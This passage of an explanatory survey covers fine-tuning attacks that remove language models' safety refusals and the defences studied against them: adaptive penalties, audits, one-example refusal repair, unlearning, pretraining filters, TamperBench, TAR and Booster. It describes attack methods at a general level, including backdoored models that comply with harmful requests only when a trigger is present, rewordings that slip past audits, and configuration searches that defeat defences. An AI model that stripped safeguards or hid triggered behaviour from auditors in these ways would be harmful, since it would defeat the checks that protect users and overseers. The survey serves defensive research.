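Their method starts by giving the current batch of training examples a risk score s between 0 and 1. The score can come from a small classifier that works on the original model's activations before it replies, or from a separate language model that grades replies. The training then combines two quantities:

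loss = (1 − β) × (error on the customer's answers) + β × (distance from the original model), with β = 0.1 + 0.8s

The distance is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. β ranges from 0.1 for a batch with no apparent risk, which keeps training close to normal, to 0.9 for a batch that looks as harmful as possible, which means the model changes little. Training then updates the parameters to reduce the combined loss and repeats the cycle with the next batch.

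The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful pairs. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate to about 97% in every model. With the adaptive penalty, the rate was between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the original models' 0.3% to 8.7%. An earlier method, which Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed in 2024, protects the first few tokens of each answer. With that method, the rate was between 4.3% and 14.0%.

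The test requests appear to be the same 300 that the models trained on. This may make the defence look more effective than it is, because the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on exactly those requests. Four other benchmarks give a better test. The average harm score on them was at most 0.105, far lower than after ordinary training, so the protection does extend to new requests.

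On purely harmful data, a penalty fixed at its maximum gave almost the same attack success rates as the adaptive version, 9.3% for one model and 6.7% for another. The adaptive version varies the penalty to interfere less with honest customers' training. Goel and colleagues tested this by tuning five models on mathematics problems, and all five ended up better at mathematics with the adaptive version than with ordinary training. But ordinary training had made four of the five worse than before, so the test doesn't represent well a job that a customer would pay for.

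A second test mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, at 1% to 9% of the data. The attack success rate stayed between 1% and 9%, compared with 63% to 95% under ordinary training. Quality on ordinary instructions, measured by how often a judge model preferred the tuned model's answers, was lower than with ordinary training in 21 of 25 comparisons, by at most six percentage points. The loss is small, but a customer with clean data would also see some of it if the classifier labeled harmless examples as risky.

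Training takes no longer than usual with the classifier and 17.5% longer with the judge model. Memory use roughly doubles unless the provider stores the original model's predictions in advance. The researchers estimate that these predictions could take up 74 gigabytes for 300 long examples. At that rate, 10,000 examples would need about 2.5 terabytes, though storing the predictions at lower precision would reduce this.

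If this defence failed, it would protect some models less than others. After tuning on mathematics, Phi-3.5-mini still complied with 19% of harmful requests, compared with 2.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers, like Hu and colleagues, tested their own method against rival ones, which may not have been tuned as carefully.

### Testing and repairing the tuned model

A test of the finished model, often called a safety audit, measures the effect of fine-tuning, whereas the controls described so far are meant to predict it from the dataset. The provider sends the model a large set of harmful requests and withholds the model if it complies with too many. The test also catches damage from harmless datasets, which contain nothing for content filters to flag.

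Testing a model on a few hundred harmful requests costs little and can detect an attack that makes the model comply with most of them, but it cannot rule out rare failures. If a model refuses all 330 requests in a test like the one by Qi and colleagues, it could still comply with up to about 0.9% of similar requests, at 95% confidence.

The bigger weakness is that a model may behave differently outside the test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose. The model gave fully harmful replies to 4.2% of the standard test requests, so it might well have passed an audit. The rate was 63.3% when the condition was present.

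The wording of a safety test can change its result even when the model has no deliberate backdoor. One GPT-4 model in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, tuned only on harmless data, gave fully harmful replies to 3.5% of plainly worded requests and 80.8% of the same requests in another form. Its average harm grade of 4.6 out of 5, mentioned earlier, comes from the second form. An auditor who uses only one form of request can therefore miss nearly all of the damage. Hu and colleagues assume a reliable safety test and leave hidden behaviours out of their study, so their filter has the same weakness.

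Audits also cause problems for honest customers. Any sensible audit would reject a model like the GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, even though the customer has done nothing wrong and can't easily tell which examples caused the failure. Repairing the model is better than refusing to release it.

#### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safety at One Shot* that a little further training on a single example can restore refusals in models whose safety training has been damaged.

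The researchers began with 256 harmful requests and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. An algorithm then searched for the example that would bring the damaged model closest to the original on harmful requests while changing it least on the customer's task. The researchers trained the damaged model briefly on that example. The best examples were general refusals, such as a refusal to help get around security measures. Refusals on narrower topics worked less well, leaving attack success rates of 0.6% to 16.4% in one model.

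The table shows attack success rates for models tuned on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Original | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The first two figures for Llama are identical to those in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, so the two papers probably draw on the same experiment. Repair also worked after training on 1,000 harmful examples. When the harmful data was mixed with a customer's task, the repair lowered performance on that task by at most 0.2 points. Adding more refusal examples improved safety only a little and made performance noticeably worse.

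Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the gradients. For a single refusal, nearly all of the gradient lay in about 20 directions, and these largely matched the directions for the whole set of refusals. One example therefore moves the model in almost the same direction as hundreds would. A few harmful examples are enough to remove refusals for much the same reason.

The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using ten examples, the minimum the service allows. Training on harmless data about writing database queries had raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%. The repair returned it to 0%, while the model's MMLU score stayed at 86.4%. This result from a real service is encouraging, but it concerns accidental damage, and they did not report repairing GPT-4.1 after an attack with harmful data.

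After repair, all three open-weight models complied with fewer harmful requests than before the attack. They may be safer, or they may now refuse too readily. The study's general tests, MMLU and MT-Bench, would hardly reveal the difference because they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A provider would want to test for wrongful refusals before repairing every customer's model this way.

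Providers may have reason to repair every model, including those that pass an audit, because repair also reduced the hidden behaviour of backdoored models, even though the repair example was unrelated to the trigger. With the trigger present, the attack success rate fell from 92.7% to 0.0% for Llama, from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen. The team mostly leaves the problem of attackers who plan around the repair to future research. The provider also has to make repair the last step, because a customer who can keep tuning the model can remove the refusals again.

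### Monitoring customers' use

After release, requests to a hosted model and its replies still go through the provider's computers, so the provider can check them, block harmful replies and close accounts. Unlike an audit, this monitoring covers the requests people actually send, including any that trigger a hidden behaviour.

The choice of tool matters for screening replies, as it does for screening datasets. Qi and colleagues tried OpenAI's moderation tool on a set of mostly harmful replies, and it flagged only 10.3% of them, so a service that relied on it to block individual replies would let most of the harmful ones through.

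Monitoring can make up for some of this by collecting evidence over time. If the tool has a 10.3% chance of flagging each harmful reply, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag in 20 harmful replies is 1 − 0.897²⁰, or about 89%. In practice the chances won't be independent, because tools that look for abusive language consistently miss politely worded answers. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, an honest company with 10,000 replies a day would also get about ten false alarms daily, so the provider has to look at the proportion of replies flagged as well as the number.

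If the provider checks replies only after delivery, it discovers a failure only after someone has received a harmful answer. Checking each reply before delivery prevents this but adds delay and cost to every request. It also requires the provider to examine the conversations of its customers' users, who may never have heard of the provider.

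## 2025: whether removing refusals adds dangerous capability

A provider's controls stop working once people have downloaded a model's parameters, so the developer of an open-weight model has to estimate before release what someone could do with it after removing the refusals. The developer needs more than an attack success rate for this, because that rate measures only how often the model complies, and the danger also depends on how useful its answers are to someone who means harm.

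### Two quantities in one number

Early studies mostly reported both in a single figure. Even the StrongREJECT score cannot show whether the instructions are correct. A simple formula separates the parts:

added help = c × (q − b)

Here c is the attack success rate, q is the average usefulness of the model's answers when it complies, and b is the usefulness of what the person could get without the model, for example from a search engine or another open model. If q is below b, the model adds nothing. The figures in the table are invented, usefulness is scored from 0 to 100, and b is set at 28.

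| Model | Usefulness of answers (q) | Added help at 2% compliance | Added help at 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Strong | 60 | 0.64 | 30.4 |

The same attack, with the same success rate, adds 16 times as much help with the strong model as with the weak one.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset from a weaker model should make a model comply with harmful requests more often while leaving the quality of its answers about the same. A few hundred short answers are enough to teach compliance, but they contain little expert knowledge.

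Some evaluators now measure the two quantities separately. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI counted how many harmful requests the model fully complied with, measured how much relevant detail the replies contained, and used other benchmarks to test the model's abilities. On openly malicious requests about hacking, the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of detail in the replies, which a compliance rate alone would not show. CAISI did not check the accuracy of the answers in its biology safeguards test, so it left part of q unmeasured.

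### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI made the most thorough attempt to measure a model's capability after an attack. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, along with a study of how dangerous the larger one could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first removed the larger model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

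The researchers removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. They reported this version's results separately so that readers could distinguish the effect of compliance from that of further training.

The capability training was on a much larger scale than the 2023 attacks that fine-tuned a model on a few hundred answers from a weaker one. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which the company considers among the best in the field, and gave the model tools such as a web browser. Assembling some of the data took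 more expertise than a novice would have.

The researchers' main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability, a level in its internal framework for severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, so differences in willingness to answer did not affect the comparison.

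| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss | Much better on many tests | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests and behind on three; about level on average in outside tests | Behind or level on every test |
| Other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

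The fine-tuned model's higher biology scores are weak evidence that training taught it much biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser. On one set of long-answer questions, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. On a more practical test, the fine-tuned model remained below the expert baseline even after training aimed at that weakness.

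The original model never refused any of the cybersecurity test tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Extra training hardly helped either. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Every model scored zero without hints on the hardest tests, which simulated whole computer networks.

In an additional experiment, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by an early version of o3, and its cybersecurity score did not improve. If examples from a more capable model did not teach those skills, a few hundred from a weaker one would be even less likely to. However, the experiment tested a single skill on a model that had already had extensive training of this kind, so it provides little evidence about subjects where a model lacks facts.

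#### The decision to release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even with strong fine-tuning. OpenAI also examined whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous, and found that another open model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

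METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI was testing its own product just before release and so had an interest in the result, which such a narrow review only partly offsets.

The study may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that their specialist data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not pretrain the model further on material that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not fine-tune the competing open models, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than the reported scores, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The differences between gpt-oss and the other open models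 were generally small, but gpt-oss did significantly better on a new test that OpenAI built for the study, even before the extra training.

The researchers point out a weakness in the comparison with other open models. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the best one available, a series of small increases can end in a dangerous model. For example, ten releases that each add three points to a hazardous ability add 30 points in total. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

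For fine-tuning attacks with small datasets, the study suggests that removing refusals gives the attacker most of the model's existing capability, and that increasing that capability much further is difficult. This is reassuring only if the model has little dangerous knowledge. The researchers did not test a small dataset written by a weaker model, but their version without refusals is close to what such an attack aims to produce.

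### Erasing knowledge after training

Removing refusals exposes what a model already knows, so several teams have tried to delete hazardous knowledge from trained models, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B and then tried to bring the knowledge back.

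They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to hazardous biology. Random guessing would score 0.25. The table shows four of the eight methods and each model's conversation score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | Knowledge after unlearning | Highest score after tampering | Conversation after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
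| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting reduced the model's score almost to the level of guessing with little damage to its conversational ability, but tampering recovered about 91% of the lost points (0.40 out of 0.44). The method that best resisted tampering left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

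Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, with no more than 16 parameter updates, recovered more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had preserved general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single update recovered more than 25 points. So little text could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters, and the unlearning methods had only made it harder to reach.

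Unlearning of this kind therefore has much the same weakness as refusal training. A developer who tests an unlearned model only by asking it questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. Che and colleagues tested only models derived from Llama 3 8B, so other models might recover more slowly.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also try to keep hazardous material out of the pretraining data. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss by filtering out harmful text and roughly halving the data from several biology sources. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology, so the halving had no substantial effect.

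In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team came from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They trained some models on all the data and others on a version without documents that appeared to concern hazardous biology.

A program searched every document for terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed any document with at least two of them, about 8.4% of the pretraining collection. Another version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that used the terms harmlessly. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

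The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of text related to hazardous biology. That is about 3,500 times as much text as Zhan and colleagues used to remove GPT-4's refusals. The best defences added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled one of those defences, left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

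Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, far above chance. Scores on that benchmark, including those that Che and colleagues reported, may therefore partly reflect skill at guessing. To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested their models without showing the options side by side.

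#### Where the protection ends

Filtering protects only when the model would have to supply the knowledge itself. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, made them worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. How much this matters in practice depends on how hard the text is to find and understand. Someone who already has the passage can read it without the model, so the model may add little.

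Ten thousand updates are also not many for a determined attacker. The researchers point out that anyone able to run a hundred could easily run thousands, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless, and truly hazardous data would probably be harder to obtain. Nobody has measured how much hazardous data an attacker would need.

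Filtering also does little about compliance. O'Brien's team attacked several versions of models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The team suggests that a model needs specific documents to learn scientific facts but can pick up a tendency, such as trying to comply with a harmful request, without them. In the formula above, filtering lowers q for the chosen subject but does not change c. A filtered model without refusals could still write a scam email, because that takes no rare knowledge.

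The experiments covered only one field and used small models that had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, but these experiments could not show whether it would. The team also tried to strengthen the protection by adding deliberately false documents about hazardous biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

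### Open models a few months behind

The gpt-oss result applies to one model in August 2025. Open models have improved a lot since then, and several organisations have estimated how far they trail the best closed models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
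| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to earlier closed models, and the lags in the table follow from their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, so its general estimate has not shrunk since then. These figures are stronger evidence that the gap is months long than that it is steadily closing.

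A gap of months between open and closed models is enough to undermine the comparison with o3. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored 140.8, o3 scored 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. The margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, but the best open models are now at least close to o3, which OpenAI used as its upper reference point. OpenAI had also begun to treat its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. If open models lag closed ones by a similar amount in biology, some open models from 2026 may have reached that level too.

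That conclusion is plausible, but it is unproven because none of these estimates measures biology separately. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other abilities, and says they don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in closed models' cyber abilities in April 2026. On a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the models behind those jumps, scored 57.2%. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open model that CAISI and AISI tested together, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

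For attacks that remove refusals, the objection matters most in fields where models refuse. GLM-5.2 declined most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the tasks in CAISI's exploit-development test, so an attacker would gain almost nothing on those tasks by removing its refusals. It refused some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did. In biology, fine-tuning on the same small dataset could produce more useful answers than it would have from a weaker 2025 model.

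The 2026 tests do not show how much more. CAISI left the refusal training in the models it tested. AISI did no special work to bring out the models' full abilities, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Neither repeated OpenAI's experiment by fine-tuning the newer open models for maximum capability.

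## 2026: attacks and defences compared across open-weight models

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of defences for open-weight models, but it was hard to tell which worked best because each team had picked its own attacks, models and tests. Hossain and colleagues checked which of three common measures of harmful output had been used to test four well-known defences, and found that no two defences had been tested with the same measure.

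The original experiments on TAR, one of those four, and on another defence, Booster, also differ in the attacker they assume and what they measure. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, which is designed for attackers who have the model's parameters, and measures how often jailbreak prompts succeeded on the attacked model. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considers a fine-tuning service whose customer mixes some harmful examples into ordinary data. It measures harmful replies and how well the model learned the customer's task.

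Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B but compared it with one rival defence applied to Llama 2 7B and another applied to Zephyr-7B, so even within one paper, some of the differences between the defences may come from the underlying models.

Developers of defences also tend to report better results than other people get. According to a 2025 review that Hossain's team cites, papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training updates, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other teams attacked them. One likely reason is that a fine-tuning attack can fail because its settings don't suit the model, and researchers who try only one configuration may credit their defence for the failure.

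### Forty tries for each attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models and defences against the same attacks. They used it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with a built-in defence.

Seven of the nine attacks were malicious. The other two trained the model on harmless text from books, to imitate a developer who weakens a model's refusals by accident. For eight of the attacks, a program tried 40 configurations on each model, using early results to choose later configurations, for a total of about 6,700 runs. The remaining attack needed seven to eight times as much computation, so the researchers used a configuration that had worked well in earlier research.

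The malicious fine-tuning attacks in TamperBench's main comparison used 1,350 examples, far more than the few dozen that were enough in 2023. TamperBench also ran smaller tests with 64 examples. It did not vary the model that wrote the answers, so it offers no evidence on whether that model's strength matters.

#### The limit on lost ability

A judge model scored the replies on StrongREJECT, and 560 questions from MMLU-Pro measured general ability. For each model and attack, the researchers discarded every attempt that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% of its original value and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

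Qwen3-8B shows why they needed this limit. It answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, so an attacked version had to score at least 53% to count. When the researchers ignored the limit and looked only for the most harmful replies, full fine-tuning left a model that scored 18%. The questions have ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other tests. In 28 cases where MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much between 79% and 89% of the time.

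The limit is imprecise because 560 questions is a fairly small sample. For a model with 45% accuracy, the margin of error is about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss the limit allows. Chance probably determined whether the researchers kept some borderline attempts, though this matters less if they used the same questions before and after the attack.

### Every model gave way

For all 21 models, including the five with built-in defences, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the limit. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average over all the malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85, so an attacker would not need to choose the best method to get a high score.

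The choice of attack made little difference. The strongest attack averaged 0.84 across the 21 models and scored highest on 14 of them. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed every parameter and 0.81 with LoRA, and the other fine-tuning variants averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Developers testing a model before release can therefore use plain LoRA to find nearly all of the damage that the strongest attack can do.

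Training on harmless data did less damage but still had an effect. The chat version of Llama 3 8B had an average score of 0.35 after training on text from books. However, this score came from a search for the most damaging configuration, which a developer with an ordinary project has no reason to run.

The judge's grades show what lies behind the scores. After the malicious attacks, the chat version of Llama 3 8B still refused 10% of requests on average. Its answers got 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. The StrongREJECT formula then gives

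(1 − 0.10) × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 = 0.85

which matches the published average. The table compares this model and Qwen3-4B with their pretrained versions. The score for the pretrained Llama comes from the same formula.

| Model after the malicious attacks | Refusals | Specificity | Convincingness | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 | 0.85 |
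| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 | 0.76 |

Meta gave refusal training to the chat version of Llama but not the pretrained version. After the attacks, the two versions refused equally often, so the training had left no measurable protection. In Qwen3-4B, a little of the effect of refusal training seems to have survived.

### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

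Llama and Qwen also differed at other sizes. Hossain's team scored all the replies again with a second judge, a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT grades. Its scores were lower overall, but the same family scored higher with both judges. The table shows the second judge's average scores after the malicious attacks.

| Model | Pretrained version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
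| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

After the attack, the Llama chat models were more harmful than their pretrained versions, while the Qwen chat models were less harmful than theirs. For Llama, the likely reason is that chat training makes a model better at following instructions, and this skill survives the attack. The researchers read ten replies from the pretrained 1B model before any attack, and nine just continued the user's text without answering. Even after LoRA training on harmful data, seven of its ten replies began by continuing the request or did nothing else. Such a model gets a low harmfulness score because it is bad at answering any request.

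Part of Qwen's apparent resistance to the attacks could come from the test itself. The chat models refused somewhat more often after the attacks, at least in the smaller sizes, but their harmful answers were slightly worse. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates of the two versions were almost equal (11% and 10%), and most of the difference came from the quality of the answers. The researchers also read ten replies from the chat version of Qwen3-4B before any attack. Five were refusals and five were incoherent. A finished chat model shouldn't give incoherent replies half the time, so the test setup may not have suited it.

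Mistral's chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had much less safety to lose. It was already answering many harmful requests before any attack, when it scored 0.64, and it scored 0.90 in the worst case afterwards. Reporting only the second figure would make its refusal training look about as fragile as Llama's. The pretrained Mistral model started at 0.31, which the researchers attribute to its poor command of instructions. Four of the ten replies they read from it were incoherent.

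#### Size gives no protection

The smallest models scored lowest after the attacks, even though they refused few requests. The pretrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters refused 12% of requests and scored 0.76 with the first judge, while the one with 8 billion refused 10% and scored 0.84. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

For larger models, the researchers ran a shorter search of 30 tries, using LoRA and only 64 harmful examples.

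| Model | Harmful examples | StrongREJECT score with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,350 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 1,350 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 64 | 0.93 |

The larger models had higher scores after training on about a twentieth as many examples. The table shows that size alone doesn't protect a model, but not that larger models are easier to attack, because the examples came from a different dataset and a more capable model writes more specific answers once it complies. The results also extend those from 2023 to newer models, with a similarly small dataset and a stricter measure than the keyword matching that Lermen and colleagues used on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On Qwen3-32B, the researchers also tried the attack that had been strongest on the smaller models, and it scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 on Qwen3-8B.

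More data helps an attacker a little, though it may also do more damage to the model's abilities. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the best attempts scored about 0.63 with 64 examples and about 0.70 with 3,000. Both scores look low compared with the others, perhaps because they come from the stricter second judge.

A search costs more than a single attack, but the cost is not prohibitive. In 2024, *Badllama 3* reported that removing a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals cost under $2.50. At that price, thirty attempts would cost under $75, excluding the cost of testing each result.

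### TAR: practising against simulated attacks

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) subjects a model to attacks during training and aims to adjust it until they stop working.

Tamirisa and colleagues start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Their program takes a copy, fine-tunes it briefly on harmful data and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then changes the parameters of the original so that the next attacked copy will be safer, and repeats the cycle with other simulated attacks. In simplified form, the program tries to

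minimise over θ: a × (average of U(attack(θ))) + b × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and attack(θ) is the copy after a simulated attack. U measures how unsafe that copy is, and R measures how much ordinary ability the original has lost. The weights a and b set the balance between U and R. Without R, the program could lower U by making the model write only nonsense, which is safe.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of a whole attack takes too much compute. The researchers therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and ignore how Δ would change with θ.

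The choice of U mattered a lot. In experiments on hazardous knowledge, the researchers first rewarded the model for a high training error under attack. The model learned to make the error enormous for the first few updates, but the simulated attacker then recovered quickly. When the researchers instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible words, the model eventually resisted throughout the simulated attack.

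They then tested the finished models with real fine-tuning attacks. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B and includes separate versions of TAR for refusals and for knowledge related to biological weapons.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success after tampering (average of 5 attacks) | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| Conversation, MT-Bench score before tampering | 8.1 | 6.3 |
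| Biosecurity questions answered correctly after tampering (average of 26 attacks) | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Questions on other subjects before tampering | 67.3% | 54.7% |

TAR protected knowledge much better than it protected refusals. Guessing would get 25% of the biosecurity questions right, so a typical attack failed to recover most of the knowledge. But TAR lowered the jailbreak success rate by only 8.6 points. This difference fits the explanation that refusal depends on a few simple changes, because an attacker has far less to restore in a model that only declines to answer. The two versions of TAR also used different measures of U, which may account for some of the gap.

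Ability fell sharply in both cases. The refusal version lost 1.8 points on MT-Bench. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples in 2023 lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by about half a point, so the defence reduced its model's score more than that attack did.

Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their results over attacks, and some attacks did much better than the average. They report that TAR was less reliable against methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, and against some training settings unlike those in the simulated attacks. An attacker can try several methods and keep the one that works, so the average makes a defence look stronger than it is.

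#### TAR in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran their search on a TAR-protected model that its developers had released. TAR clearly makes many attacks less effective. After the malicious attacks, the protected model refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A refusal scores 0 on StrongREJECT, so the protected model's average score was at most 0.62, while the undefended model averaged 0.85. With the second judge, the averages were 0.41 for the protected model and 0.76 for the undefended one.

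The worst case improved much less. The highest attack score fell only from 0.88 on the undefended model to 0.76 on the protected one. Someone who tried all nine attacks would still end up with a model that answers most harmful requests.

The TAR-protected model was also less capable before any attack. It answered about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while the undefended model answered about 45% correctly. In 22% of its replies, the protected model did not give the required answer letter. When a judge model graded the content of the replies instead, accuracy rose only to 24%, so most of the drop was a real loss of ability. The limit on lost ability was also easier for an attacker to meet, because it compared the attacked model with the protected one. An attack on the TAR model had to preserve an accuracy of only about 16%.

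The researchers then applied TAR themselves to three models, using the original code. TAR reduced the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama 3 8B and had no effect on the pretrained version or on Qwen3-8B.

### Booster: making each harmful step count for less

Booster has a more modest goal, which is to slow harmful training down. As in TAR, the developer needs some harmful examples to train against, along with ordinary examples of refusal. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 of each. The model's parameters θ are adjusted to

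minimise over θ: f(θ) + λ × [h(θ) − h(θ′)]

The first part, f, is the usual error on the refusal examples. The second part uses h, the error on the harmful examples, which is high when the model is unlikely to write harmful answers. θ′ is the parameters after one simulated step of harmful training, so the bracket measures how much that step would help an attacker. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes that help.

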